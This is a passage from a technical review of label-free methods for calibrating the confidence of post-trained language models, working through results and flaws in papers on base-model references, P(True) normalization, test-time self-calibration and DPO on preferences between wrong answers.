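Averaging over tokens may also contribute to the error. Suppose a model is unsure who wrote a book and gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.3. Given that token, it assigns the remaining two tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 1.0. The average is 0.75, although the model gave the whole name a probability of only about 0.29. Multiplying the probabilities would avoid this but would penalize long answers, which is why Tan and colleagues use the average.

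This problem doesn't arise on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. On those questions, ReEval had a lower ECE than DACA for all three models in the study: 0.038 against 0.047 for Llama, 0.039 against 0.070 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.047 against 0.056 for Olmo2-7B-Instruct.

In the same comparison, labelled temperature scaling left Qwen at 0.226. This poor result more likely comes from how the labelled baseline was fitted than from adjusting only a single number, since DACA does that too. This weakens the earlier suggestion that adjusting a single number can be inadequate even with labels.

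ReEval's confidence still can't reflect what a model gained in post-training. When the two models choose different options, the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less probability than its own. In the example with 20% disagreement, ReEval's confidence is below 30% on answers that are right 50% of the time, so the average shortfall is more than 0.04.

### A cheaper version that imitates the base model

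ReEval requires running a second model of the same size for every answer. BaseCal-Proj avoids this by learning to predict the base model's final hidden state, from which that model computes its next-token probabilities:

1. Have the post-trained model answer about 10,000 questions. No correct answers are necessary.
2. Feed each question and answer to both models and record their final hidden states at every token.
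3. Fit a linear map, W × h + b, that turns the post-trained model's state h into the best approximation of the base model's state, as measured by squared distance.
4. For a new answer, apply the map to the post-trained model's hidden states.
5. Pass the results through the base model's output layer and average the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Only the map and the output layer have to run for each new answer. Averaged over three models and five question sets, ECE was 0.186 with this version, 0.164 with ReEval and 0.370 with the models' own probabilities.

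The map also transfers well to other questions. When Tan and colleagues fitted it for Llama on one question set and applied it to another, its average ECE barely changed, while temperature scaling with labels became much worse. The map learns the relationship between the two models' hidden states, which seems to vary little with accuracy. But it also preserves the base model's errors, and the map's error on Natural Questions remains large whichever question set it is trained on.

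Imitating the base model more closely doesn't always improve calibration. On TriviaQA, replacing the linear map with a small neural network reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.139 to 0.050, below the base model's own 0.112. The network's mistakes must have offset some of the base model's overconfidence. For Llama, the same change raised ECE from 0.039 to 0.153. A developer without labels can measure how closely the map imitates the base model, but not whether a deviation improves or worsens calibration.

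Two later methods also use the base model as the reference. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) argues that matching final confidence misses changes that post-training makes in a model's intermediate layers. *SupportCal* (2026) fits one temperature against the post-trained model's own base model, but uses pre-trained reference models to set each question's weight. These weights can't reveal a mistake that all the reference models share.

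### Why the agreed questions are a poor guide to the hard ones

The two models usually disagree more on harder questions, which leaves DACA with fewer questions to fit on. It estimates only one number, so a small set can be enough, and unlabelled questions are often plentiful. A more serious problem is that the questions the models agree on tend to be easier than the rest.

Suppose that in the earlier example, with four options per question, the post-trained model starts with 95% confidence where the models agree and 90% where they differ. DACA fits T on the first group, lowering 95% to match the accuracy of 80%. This takes a T of about 1.63 if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other options. The same T lowers 90% to 72%, but the model is right on only 50% of those questions. Average confidence is now 78% and accuracy is 74%, so DACA leaves the model overconfident by 4 points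 instead of underconfident by 4 points.

If the models differ on 60% of a harder set and the other rates stay the same, confidence averages 75% and accuracy 62%. Overconfidence has grown to 13 points, but the fit would not show it because the match on the agreed questions is still perfect. The disagreement rate can be measured without labels, though, and a high rate is a warning that DACA is applying a temperature to many questions unlike those used to fit it.

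Even on the agreed questions, a calibrated base model isn't always a correct reference. If the base model in the example had 70% confidence on every question, it would still be calibrated overall. But accuracy on the agreed questions would still be 80%, because agreement with a more accurate model is evidence that an answer is right. DACA would then make the post-trained model underconfident on those questions. Luo and colleagues trust the base model's confidence wherever the two models agree, which requires the base model to be calibrated on the agreed questions specifically. Only labels can confirm that.

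Another limit is that developers of many of the strongest systems don't release the base models or hidden states. BaseCal-Proj can't run without those, and Tan and colleagues list closed models as a limitation. ReEval needs only the text of an answer, so in principle an unrelated base model could score the answer, but Tan and colleagues tested each model only with its own base model.

### Reasoning models

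The tests of DACA and BaseCal used short answers, without the long chains of thought that reasoning models usually write first. Zollo and colleagues tested base-model confidence on five Qwen3 reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and compared the results with self-consistency from 100 samples. The paired base model scored either the whole response, including the reasoning, or the final answer alone.

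The table averages the results over the five models. Its calibration errors are based on the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, as on the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard.

| Question set | Accuracy | Error, base model on whole response | Error, base model on final answer | Error, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.91 | 0.401 | 0.807 | 0.037 |
| PolyMath (multilingual mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.362 | 0.675 | 0.064 |
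| SciQ (science) | 0.61 | 0.245 | 0.608 | 0.168 |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.479 | 0.123 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 0.38 | 0.136 | 0.346 | 0.204 |

The errors on mathematics must be mostly underconfidence. The models got 91% of GSM8K right, so even 100% confidence in every answer would be only 9 points too high on average. An error of 0.807 means the base model gave very low probabilities to answers that were usually right. That makes sense when it is given only the final number, since it would have to solve the problem without any working.

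Including the reasoning reduced the error but made the ranking worse. With the whole response, AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.43 on all five question sets, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. With the final answer alone, AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.54.

The base model had a smaller error than self-consistency only on WebQuestions. Its AUROC there was only 0.43, so its error was probably low because its typical confidence happened to be near the models' low accuracy.

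Zollo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning and greater ability make the post-trained model's responses too different from the text the base model learned to predict. A long response also contains many routine words whose probabilities have little to do with whether the conclusion is right. The experiment covers only one model family, and the comparison method had the advantage of 100 samples per question. Even with these limitations, an AUROC below 0.5 is a failure because it is worse than chance.

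The failure seems to depend more on the reasoning than on the model. Luo and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-8B, one of the five models in this test, on MMLU, where DACA reduced its ECE from 16.4% to 8.4%. They prompted it for only the letter of the correct option, so the base model had no chain of reasoning to score.

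## Using the model's true-or-false judgement of its own answers

A post-trained model can also supply a proxy label by judging its own answer. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when prompted to judge whether its answer is correct, and computing it takes only one short extra pass. The argument for using it is that models are better at recognizing wrong answers than at producing right ones. This is plausible for some tasks, since multiplying two primes to check a factorization is far easier than finding them.

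### What the theory supports

Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, built a training method on this claim. For theoretical support they cite an inequality that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved for base models:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Generation error is the probability that the model's output is wrong. Miscalibration is usually small after pre-training. When it is small and there are far more wrong outputs than valid ones, classification error is at most about half of generation error.

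But the classifier here differs from P(True). It accepts an output if the base model's probability of generating it exceeds 1/|E|. Half of its test items are valid outputs and half are errors picked uniformly at random, whereas P(True) has to detect the errors the model actually makes.

Suppose a model has to give someone's birthday, so there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. It gives the right date 40% of the time and one particular wrong date 60% of the time. Both probabilities are above the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier accepts both dates and rejects all the others. Its only mistake is accepting one of the 364 wrong dates, so its classification error is about 0.1%. But it accepts every answer the model gives, and 60% of those answers are wrong.

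The inequality also holds when a model can't judge its answers at all. A model that gives all 365 dates the same probability has a generation error of 99.7% and a classification error of 50%, the same as a coin flip. The inequality therefore doesn't support the use Hedna and colleagues make of it. It also doesn't imply that the gap between judging and generating grows with scale, as they expect.

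The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems step by step. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had solved correctly. This is weak evidence that they can tell correct steps from incorrect ones, because a model that accepted every step would make the two shares equal, and if most steps were wrong, a model that rejected every step would also judge more steps accurately than it had solved. For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap between judging and answering only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training, and cites earlier work that found no gap on Natural Questions.

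### Why P(True) runs high

Putting an answer in the prompt can make a model more inclined to accept it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) call this suggestibility in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. In their example, a model that knows nothing about a person gives 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to 1990.

In a test on 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B judged ten candidate answers to each question separately, giving each a probability of being true, P(True). Only one of several conflicting answers can be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1. The total was often higher, and its mean and median were greater on questions the model had answered wrongly. P(True) therefore tended to be more inflated where the model was less reliable, although some wrongly answered questions had totals near zero.

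Hedna and colleagues say that P(True) is consistently better calibrated than the confidence a model states, but their own results for raw P(True) don't show this. Its ECE was 0.161 for Llama 3.2-3B and 0.248 for Phi 3.5-Mini, almost the same as for stated confidence (0.170 and 0.251). For Gemma 2-2B it was 0.369, much worse than the 0.256 for stated confidence.

### Comparing the answer with alternatives

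Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for suggestibility by dividing P(True) by the total over the answer and its alternatives:

confidence = P(a) / max(1, P(a) + Σₖ wₖ × P(dₖ))

P(a) is P(True) for the model's answer, and P(dₖ) is P(True) for alternative k, which the model also generates. The weight wₖ comes from a small language model that checks whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The weight is low if alternative k repeats another alternative or doesn't conflict with the answer. Taking the maximum with 1 keeps the division from raising confidence when P(True) is low for the answer and all the alternatives.

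Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, the answer is 1931, and there are four alternative dates. All the dates conflict, so every weight is 1.

| Candidate | P(True) if the model is guessing | P(True) if the model has the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 (the answer) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1932 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 1930 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 1928 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1913 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 2.40 | 1.00 |
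| Normalized confidence | 0.375 | 0.90 |

Raw P(True) is the same in both cases, so you can identify the guess only by looking at the alternatives. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed the weights, the ECE of normalized P(True) for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than not normalizing.

Their full method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), averages this number with self-consistency. The two signals can complement each other because a model's most probable answer is often not the one it judges most likely to be true. For Qwen3-8B, these two answers matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. DINCO uses five alternatives and five sampled answers per question. The table compares DINCO with its components on trivia and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for frontier models.

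| Source of confidence | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Self-consistency | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Normalized P(True) | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 | 0.105 | 0.662 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

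Normalizing P(True) removes most of the large overconfidence on SimpleQA. Normalized P(True) ranks answers better than self-consistency on TriviaQA but worse on SimpleQA. This suggests that P(True) loses more of its value than self-consistency does on harder questions, although the results on the two datasets also come from different models.

DINCO also performs much worse without token probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. When GPT-4.1 stated its confidence in words or numbers instead, its AUROC on SimpleQA fell to 0.605. Its Brier score was 0.251, no better than assigning a confidence of 0.5 to every answer.

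The model has to judge each alternative in a separate prompt. If one prompt contains them all, the model can make its probabilities add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency. Chhikara's *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) uses a method that looks similar, giving the model a list of options before it answers. This cut GPT-4o's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.450 to 0.037 and raised its accuracy from 35% to 73%, but the list always included the right answer, which nobody can ensure without already knowing it.

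### Training the model toward its own judgement

DINCO needs about ten model calls for every question. Hedna and colleagues' method, SECL, instead trains the model while it is in use, so that the confidence it states moves toward normalized P(True):

1. **Answer.** The model answers each question and states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, where 7 means 70–80%. SECL averages over the probabilities of all ten digits to get a confidence c.
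2. **Detect a change.** SECL tracks the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which is higher when they are more spread out. It adds up the amounts by which entropy exceeds its running average plus a small tolerance. When this sum has risen far enough above its lowest point, training starts and covers the next 50 questions.
3. **Compute a target.** The original model, without any of the training so far, gives P(True) for the answer and the alternatives. Normalizing these gives the target c*.
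4. **Skip small differences.** If c and c* are in the same or neighbouring ten-point ranges, there is no update.
5. **Make a bounded update.** Otherwise, SECL limits the difference c* − c to between −0.15 and 0.15 and trains the model to move c by half of that. The training changes only a small set of added weights, about 0.01–0.02% of the model's size.
6. **Keep the changes.** The added weights carry over to later questions. Outside the training periods, the model simply answers and states its confidence.

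The sum in step 2 responds only to rising entropy. If the model moves on to questions it answers very confidently but wrongly, entropy may fall, in which case no training will start.

The target has a temperature τ but no weights and no maximum with 1:

c* = P(a)^(1/τ) / (P(a)^(1/τ) + Σₖ P(dₖ)^(1/τ))

This is the version in the study's appendix. The main text has exp(P/τ) instead of P^(1/τ). With τ = 0.7 and four alternatives, the main-text version could never give a target above 0.51, and it doesn't fit the reported results. For the guessing model in the bridge example, the target is 0.45 with τ = 0.7, 0.375 with τ = 1 and 0.26 with τ = 3. If the model states 0.85 and the target is 0.45, the difference of −0.40 becomes −0.15, and the update moves the model toward 0.775.

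### Results on 2,000 questions

Hedna and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA, in that order. SECL trained the models on only 6% to 26% of the questions and barely changed overall accuracy.

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, normalized P(True) | ECE, SECL | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, normalized P(True) | AUROC, SECL |
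|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

SECL reduced ECE by 56% to 78% and ended with a lower ECE than its own target. But it ranked answers worse than the target for all four models, and worse than the original stated confidence for three of them. Its Brier scores for Gemma and Phi were 0.254 and 0.251, worse than the 0.250 and 0.223 it would have scored by using each model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer.

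The ECE reductions also depend on pooling the four datasets, because overconfidence on one can cancel underconfidence on another. Gemma's ECE after SECL was 0.356 on GSM8K, 0.054 on MMLU, 0.144 on ARC and 0.210 on TruthfulQA. These average 0.191, more than three times the pooled figure of 0.056. When ECE is averaged across datasets, SECL reduces it by about 60% and 53% for the two Llama models and about 30% for Gemma and Phi. Phi's advantage over its target almost disappears, with an ECE of 0.174 compared with the target's 0.177.

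SECL's effect on calibration also depends on the order and number of questions. With the datasets in reverse order, it lowered Llama 3.1-8B's ECE only from 0.225 to 0.189. On a stream of 4,000 questions, it raised Phi's ECE from 0.192 to 0.259.

When Hedna and colleagues used self-consistency as the target instead, Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose to 0.432. They conclude that the quality of the target limits the result. That can't be the whole explanation, because self-consistency had an ECE of 0.093 before training, lower than that of the normalized P(True) that worked for Gemma and Phi. A target's own calibration apparently doesn't reliably predict how well calibrated the trained model will be.

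### Where labels entered

SECL's updates use no correctness labels, but its temperature settings apparently did. Hedna and colleagues chose τ for each model in exploratory runs. Their comparison of temperatures gives these ECEs for normalized P(True), with the chosen setting in bold:

| τ | Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 2-2B | Phi 3.5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.118 | 0.270 | 0.255 | 0.172 |
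| 0.7 | **0.065** | 0.234 | 0.215 | 0.168 |
| 1.0 | 0.083 | 0.195 | 0.180 | 0.161 |
| 1.5 | 0.169 | 0.153 | **0.141** | **0.154** |
| 3.0 | 0.247 | **0.120** | 0.143 | 0.245 |

Each chosen temperature has the lowest ECE in its column, and those ECEs match the main results exactly. Computing ECE requires correctness labels, so the choice seems to have relied on labels for the test questions.

Even without this tuning, at τ = 1, normalized P(True) has a lower ECE than stated confidence for all four models, though only by 0.03 for Llama 3.1-8B. But a poorly chosen τ can make the target worse calibrated than the confidence the model already states. This would happen for Llama 3.2-3B at τ = 3, the best setting for Llama 3.1-8B.

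Hedna and colleagues also used labels to choose the models. They selected these four because their normalized P(True) was better calibrated than their stated confidence. For a fifth model, Qwen2.5-3B, normalized P(True) was the worse calibrated of the two at every temperature they tried. A developer without labels can't tell which measure is better calibrated for their own model.

### Self-judgement on harder questions

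Two of the four datasets are school-level tests, and none consists of expert research questions. The hardest case was Gemma on GSM8K, where it answered about 18% of questions correctly. Normalized P(True) had an ECE of 0.395 in that case, and SECL only reduced ECE from 0.549 to 0.356.

Normalization can set the target too high when a model can't judge the candidates. If the model gives all five the same P(True), the target is 0.2. That is sensible for a multiple-choice question with five options, but much too high for an open question that the model gets right 2% of the time. If the model finds every candidate implausible, with a P(True) of 0.02 for its own answer and 0.002 for each of four alternatives, the target with τ = 1 is 0.71. DINCO would leave that confidence at 0.02 because it never divides by less than 1. Neither method helps when the model is confident in a wrong answer. If that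 answer has a P(True) of 0.95 and the four alternatives have 0.02 each, the confidence is still 0.92.

There is some evidence that the ranking survives as questions become more specialized. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, tested five models on three datasets, from general questions to medical entrance exams. The results for P(True) from the strongest and smallest models were:

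| Dataset | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Ministral-3-3B: accuracy | Ministral-3-3B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65% | 0.71 | 36% | 0.57 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 56% | 0.62 | 35% | 0.67 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 42% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.65 |

AUROC doesn't fall steadily with accuracy, but it is modest throughout. Kapikiran and colleagues describe their results as stable calibration, although AUROC can't detect overconfidence. They also found that showing a model its own candidate answers together and having it choose among them usually gave the worst ranking of all the self-judgement methods.

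Results on the level of confidence are less encouraging. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models' estimates of their own success with their accuracy on standard and hard tasks. Estimates based on the models' ratings of effort shifted toward overconfidence on the hard tasks for all twelve models, with estimated success minus accuracy rising by 0.03 to 0.24.

On a much harder test, a model's forecasts again ranked problems usefully but were badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). The AUROC was 0.714, though nine successes are too few to measure it precisely. The model made these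 forecasts before it attempted the problems, and its judgements of finished answers might be better.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models recognized fewer correct answers as problems became harder, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no consistent change. The models often checked an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of the correct answers they rejected involved a mistake in the new solution. A model that checks its own answer this way is largely repeating the agreement test, so it will probably miss a mistake that it makes consistently.

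## Training on synthetic preferences between wrong answers

It can be easier to tell which of two answers is closer to the truth than whether either is right. Suppose the shortest path between two points in a network has length 5, and a model proposes one path of length 8 and another of length 11. Both answers are wrong, but the first is less wrong, and anyone can check this by adding up the edge lengths along each path, without knowing the shortest path. A pair like this, with the less wrong answer marked as better, is a wrong-over-wrong preference.

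In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) proposed training on preferences between wrong answers when no right answer is available. They expected the model to give more right answers and its wrong answers to become less wrong. They also expected better calibration, reasoning that a model that learns finer distinctions between wrong answers should have more reliable confidence.

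The preference for 8 over 11 is the same whether the model finds the shortest path 5% or 95% of the time. The pair therefore carries no direct information about how confident the model should be, so any improvement in calibration from training on such pairs must be indirect.

### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. Remove the right ones. **This step uses correctness labels**, because Yao and colleagues wanted to test the worst case, in which a model never produces a right answer.
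3. Form every possible pair from the remaining answers. Ten wrong answers give 45 pairs.
4. Rank the two answers in each pair and drop ties.
5. Train the model with DPO on a sample of 4,000 pairs.

They compared four main ways of doing step 4:

- **Frequency.** The answer that appears more often among the ten ranks higher.
- **Token probability.** The answer to which a model gives the higher probability ranks higher.
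- **Pairwise comparison.** An LLM judge reads both answers and picks the better one, then does so again with the answers in the opposite order. The pair survives only if the same answer wins both times.
- **Scores.** A judge reads five answers at once and grades the correctness of each from 0 to 5. Only pairs with a large enough difference in score survive, for example the half or the tenth of all pairs with the widest gaps.

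To check the rankings, Yao and colleagues needed tasks on which they could measure how wrong an answer is. They used four. In Knowledge Crosswords, the model picks entities for three blanks, and the measure is the share of blanks it fills correctly. For biographies, it is the share of facts that Wikipedia passages support. For commonsense questions, a separate model rates how plausible each option is. For shortest paths, the measure is

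closeness = 1 − |w − w*| / (w_max − w*)

where w is the length of the proposed path, w* that of the shortest path, and w_max that of the longest path that visits no point twice. If w_max is 15 in the example, the path of length 8 scores 0.7 and the path of length 11 scores 0.4.

These measures mostly depend on knowing the right answer, so they wouldn't be available on a task without labels. They also provide an oracle ranking, which orders each pair by the measure itself and serves as a reference for the training experiments.

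### How well models rank wrong answers

The table gives each method's accuracy at ranking pairs of wrong answers from Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking method | Pairs kept | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer ranks higher | widest tenth | 0.474 |
| Frequency | widest tenth | 0.566 |
| Llama-3-8B's token probabilities | widest tenth | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o compares, one order | all | 0.562 |
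| GPT-4o compares, both orders | consistent only | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o scores | all | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o scores | widest half | 0.641 |
| GPT-4o scores | widest tenth | 0.709 |

The 0.393 for unfiltered scores looks worse than guessing because a tie counts as a failure, and GPT-4o often gave both answers the same score.

Answer frequency and token probability do only slightly better than chance at identifying which of two wrong answers is closer to the truth. Earlier sections used both signals for a different task, separating right answers from wrong ones. A common mistake may well be no closer to the truth than a rare one.

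Checking both orders removes many unreliable judgements. GPT-4o picked the same answer both times in 59.8% of pairs, Llama-3-8B in 28.6% and GPT-3.5 in 12.8%. A judge that chose at random each time would be consistent in 50% of pairs, so the two weaker judges must have chosen largely by position.

Rankings of wrong answers are least reliable when the answers are worst. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers on Knowledge Crosswords and examined the pairs with the widest score gaps. The scores correctly ranked an answer with two correct blanks above an answer with one 87% of the time, but ranked one correct blank above none only 53% of the time. On a harder set of graph problems and chess puzzles, the same method ranked only 54% of pairs correctly overall, and pairwise comparisons checked in both orders ranked 57% correctly.

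GPT-4o also had trouble ranking its own wrong answers. Using its widest-margin scores, it ranked 40% to 59% of its own pairs correctly, depending on the task, compared with 53% to 84% for the other two models' answers. Yao and colleagues count self-evaluation as a failed method.

Part of the drop may have a simpler cause, since the questions that GPT-4o gets wrong are probably harder for any judge. On GPT-4o's biographies and shortest paths, two Gemini judges did no better than GPT-4o itself, with all three between 0.57 and 0.60. On commonsense questions, however, they ranked 82% and 73% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, while GPT-4o managed 52%. (Each judge's widest tenth contains different pairs, so the comparison is rough. The Knowledge Crosswords figures for GPT-4o's answers are nearly all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that only five or ten pairs were left.)

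### What the DPO loss controls

Given a question q, a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(c|q) / π_ref(c|q)) − log(π(r|q) / π_ref(r|q)) ] )

averaged over all pairs. Here π(c|q) is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen answer, and π_ref(c|q) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. The first logarithm is positive if training has made the chosen answer more probable, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given change in the probabilities.

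At the start of training, both logarithms are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) also gives the gradient, in which each pair's weight is proportional to 1 minus the value of σ, so pairs that the model already separates well count for less.

Yao and colleagues print this formula with β multiplying only the first logarithm, which must be a mistake. *FocalPO* (2025) explains that in DPO, the reward of an answer is β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's cancels that term and leaves β on both logarithms.

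The difference would matter if anyone trained with the printed version. With β = 0.1, halving the probability of both answers would cut the printed loss from 0.69 to 0.43 without making the model any better at telling them apart. Yao and colleagues used standard training software, so the error is probably only in the paper.

The correct loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose that before training a model gives the path of length 8 a probability of 0.10 and the path of length 11 a probability of 0.20, and that β is 0.1. The last three rows are possible results of training:

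| | Probability of 8 | Probability of 11 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.693 |
| Result A | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.640 |
| Result B | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.640 |
| Result C | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.640 |

The ratio of the first probability to the second triples in every result, so the loss is the same. But the model gives half of its probability to these two wrong answers in A, and only an eighth in C. DPO therefore teaches the ranking without determining the level of confidence. Result C is a realistic possibility. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) discusses cases in which the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability to answers outside the training data.

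### The confidence behind the results

Yao and colleagues compute confidence from token probabilities, but this printed formula is also wrong. They define the negative log-likelihood of an answer as NLL = −Σ log pₜ, summed over its tokens, and the confidence as exp(NLL). For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this gives 2.78, which can't be a probability. The correct formula, exp(−NLL), gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

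Even the corrected formula can't have produced the reported ECE of 0.576. The probability of a whole biography is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so it is practically zero. Only 2.7% of the original model's biographies counted as right, so confidence near zero would give an ECE of about 0.027. The calculation must have adjusted for length, most likely by averaging NLL over the tokens before taking the exponential.

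In one example, NLL rises from 0.255 to 0.373 for an equally wrong shortest-path answer. If these are averages per token, confidence falls from about 0.77 to 0.69. The answer includes several lines of working, so these figures mainly measure how predictable the wording is.

### The effect on Llama-3-8B

GPT-4o ranked the pairs used to train Llama-3-8B. The table shows the results when Llama-3-8B itself generated all the wrong answers. The second column gives the average ranking accuracy over the four tasks.

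| Ranking used for training | Ranking accuracy | ECE, Crosswords | ECE, biographies | ECE, commonsense | ECE, shortest path | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.235 | 0.576 | 0.053 | 0.649 | – |
| Order-checked comparisons | 0.63 | 0.096 | 0.500 | 0.049 | 0.493 | −0.094 |
| Scores, widest half | 0.64 | 0.251 | 0.580 | 0.039 | 0.551 | −0.023 |
| Scores, widest tenth | 0.69 | 0.315 | 0.561 | 0.020 | 0.578 | −0.010 |
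| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.279 | 0.440 | 0.064 | 0.596 | −0.034 |

At best, ECE fell by more than half on Knowledge Crosswords and by about a quarter on shortest paths. On commonsense questions, ECE was already low, and the changes are too small to distinguish from sampling error.

The biography figures depend heavily on a threshold. A biography counts as right only if Wikipedia passages support more than 90% of its facts, but before training they supported about 54% on average. The model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, so it was at most 0.60. That is at most about 6 points above the average share of supported facts, so most of the 0.576 ECE comes from counting mostly accurate biographies as wrong.

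The published headline improvement in calibration, "up to 9.4%", is the 0.094 fall in ECE in the second row. That was the best result from eight training sets, four of which mixed wrong answers from all three models. Yao and colleagues report that ECE fell by an average of 0.044 across all eight. Average accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points, even though none of the training answers was right.

### Why better rankings did not give better calibration

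The oracle ranks every pair correctly by the task's own measure, but it improved calibration only about a third as much as comparisons that were right 63% of the time. Across all their experiments, Yao and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.013) between ranking accuracy and the improvement in ECE. However, more accurate rankings went with better calibration on biographies, and the oracle gave the largest improvement of all, 0.079, when the wrong answers came from three models.

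Splitting the change in ECE into two parts helps explain the weak relationship. An overconfident model can improve by being right more often or by becoming less confident. The ceiling on average confidence, accuracy plus ECE, shows roughly how much each part contributed. These are averages over the four tasks, again for training on Llama-3-8B's own answers:

| Ranking used for training | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | Change in ceiling on confidence |
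|---|---|---|---|
| Order-checked comparisons | +0.041 | −0.094 | −0.053 |
| Scores, widest half | +0.028 | −0.023 | +0.005 |
| Scores, widest tenth | +0.060 | −0.010 | +0.050 |
| Oracle | +0.041 | −0.034 | +0.007 |

Scores with the widest margins raised accuracy the most, but confidence seems to have risen almost as much, so ECE hardly changed. The same happened with the mixed answers, where these scores raised accuracy by 0.070 and the ceiling by 0.047. Order-checked comparisons raised accuracy less, and more than half of their improvement in ECE came from the lower ceiling.

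A better ranking can help the model find better answers without correcting its confidence, because the loss doesn't set the level of confidence. Whether confidence rises or falls during training depends on other factors, including which pairs remain after filtering.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of how much the selection of pairs can matter. A model with one adjustable parameter chooses among three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, starting with equal probabilities. When the training data compared each pair of answers equally often, DPO gave the best answer the highest probability, 0.48. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the other two answers, the best answer got the lowest probability, 0.21, and the average reward was lower than before training. The effect may be weaker in a large language model, which is far more flexible.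 But a margin filter and an order check both change how often each kind of pair appears, so both can affect what the model learns.

Yao and colleagues suggest that wide margins hurt calibration because they remove the close cases, so the model isn't trained on difficult distinctions. Some of the results fit this explanation: the widest half gave a better ECE than the widest tenth with both sources of answers, and the oracle, which has no margin filter, did better than either. The order-checked comparisons fit it less well, because that filter discards about 40% of pairs, presumably including many of the close ones, and still gave the best result on the model's own answers.

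The training settings may also explain the differences in confidence, and the results don't separate their effect from that of the pairs. Yao and colleagues searched over learning rates and trained for one, three or five passes through the data, so the rows of the table may come from runs of different lengths. Longer training could easily change confidence by a few points. They also used a single random seed.

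Order-checked training may also have mostly made the model less confident about everything, which a temperature above 1 would do much more easily. AUROC would help show whether this happened, but Yao and colleagues used only ECE to measure calibration.

### Adding right answers, and moving to new tasks

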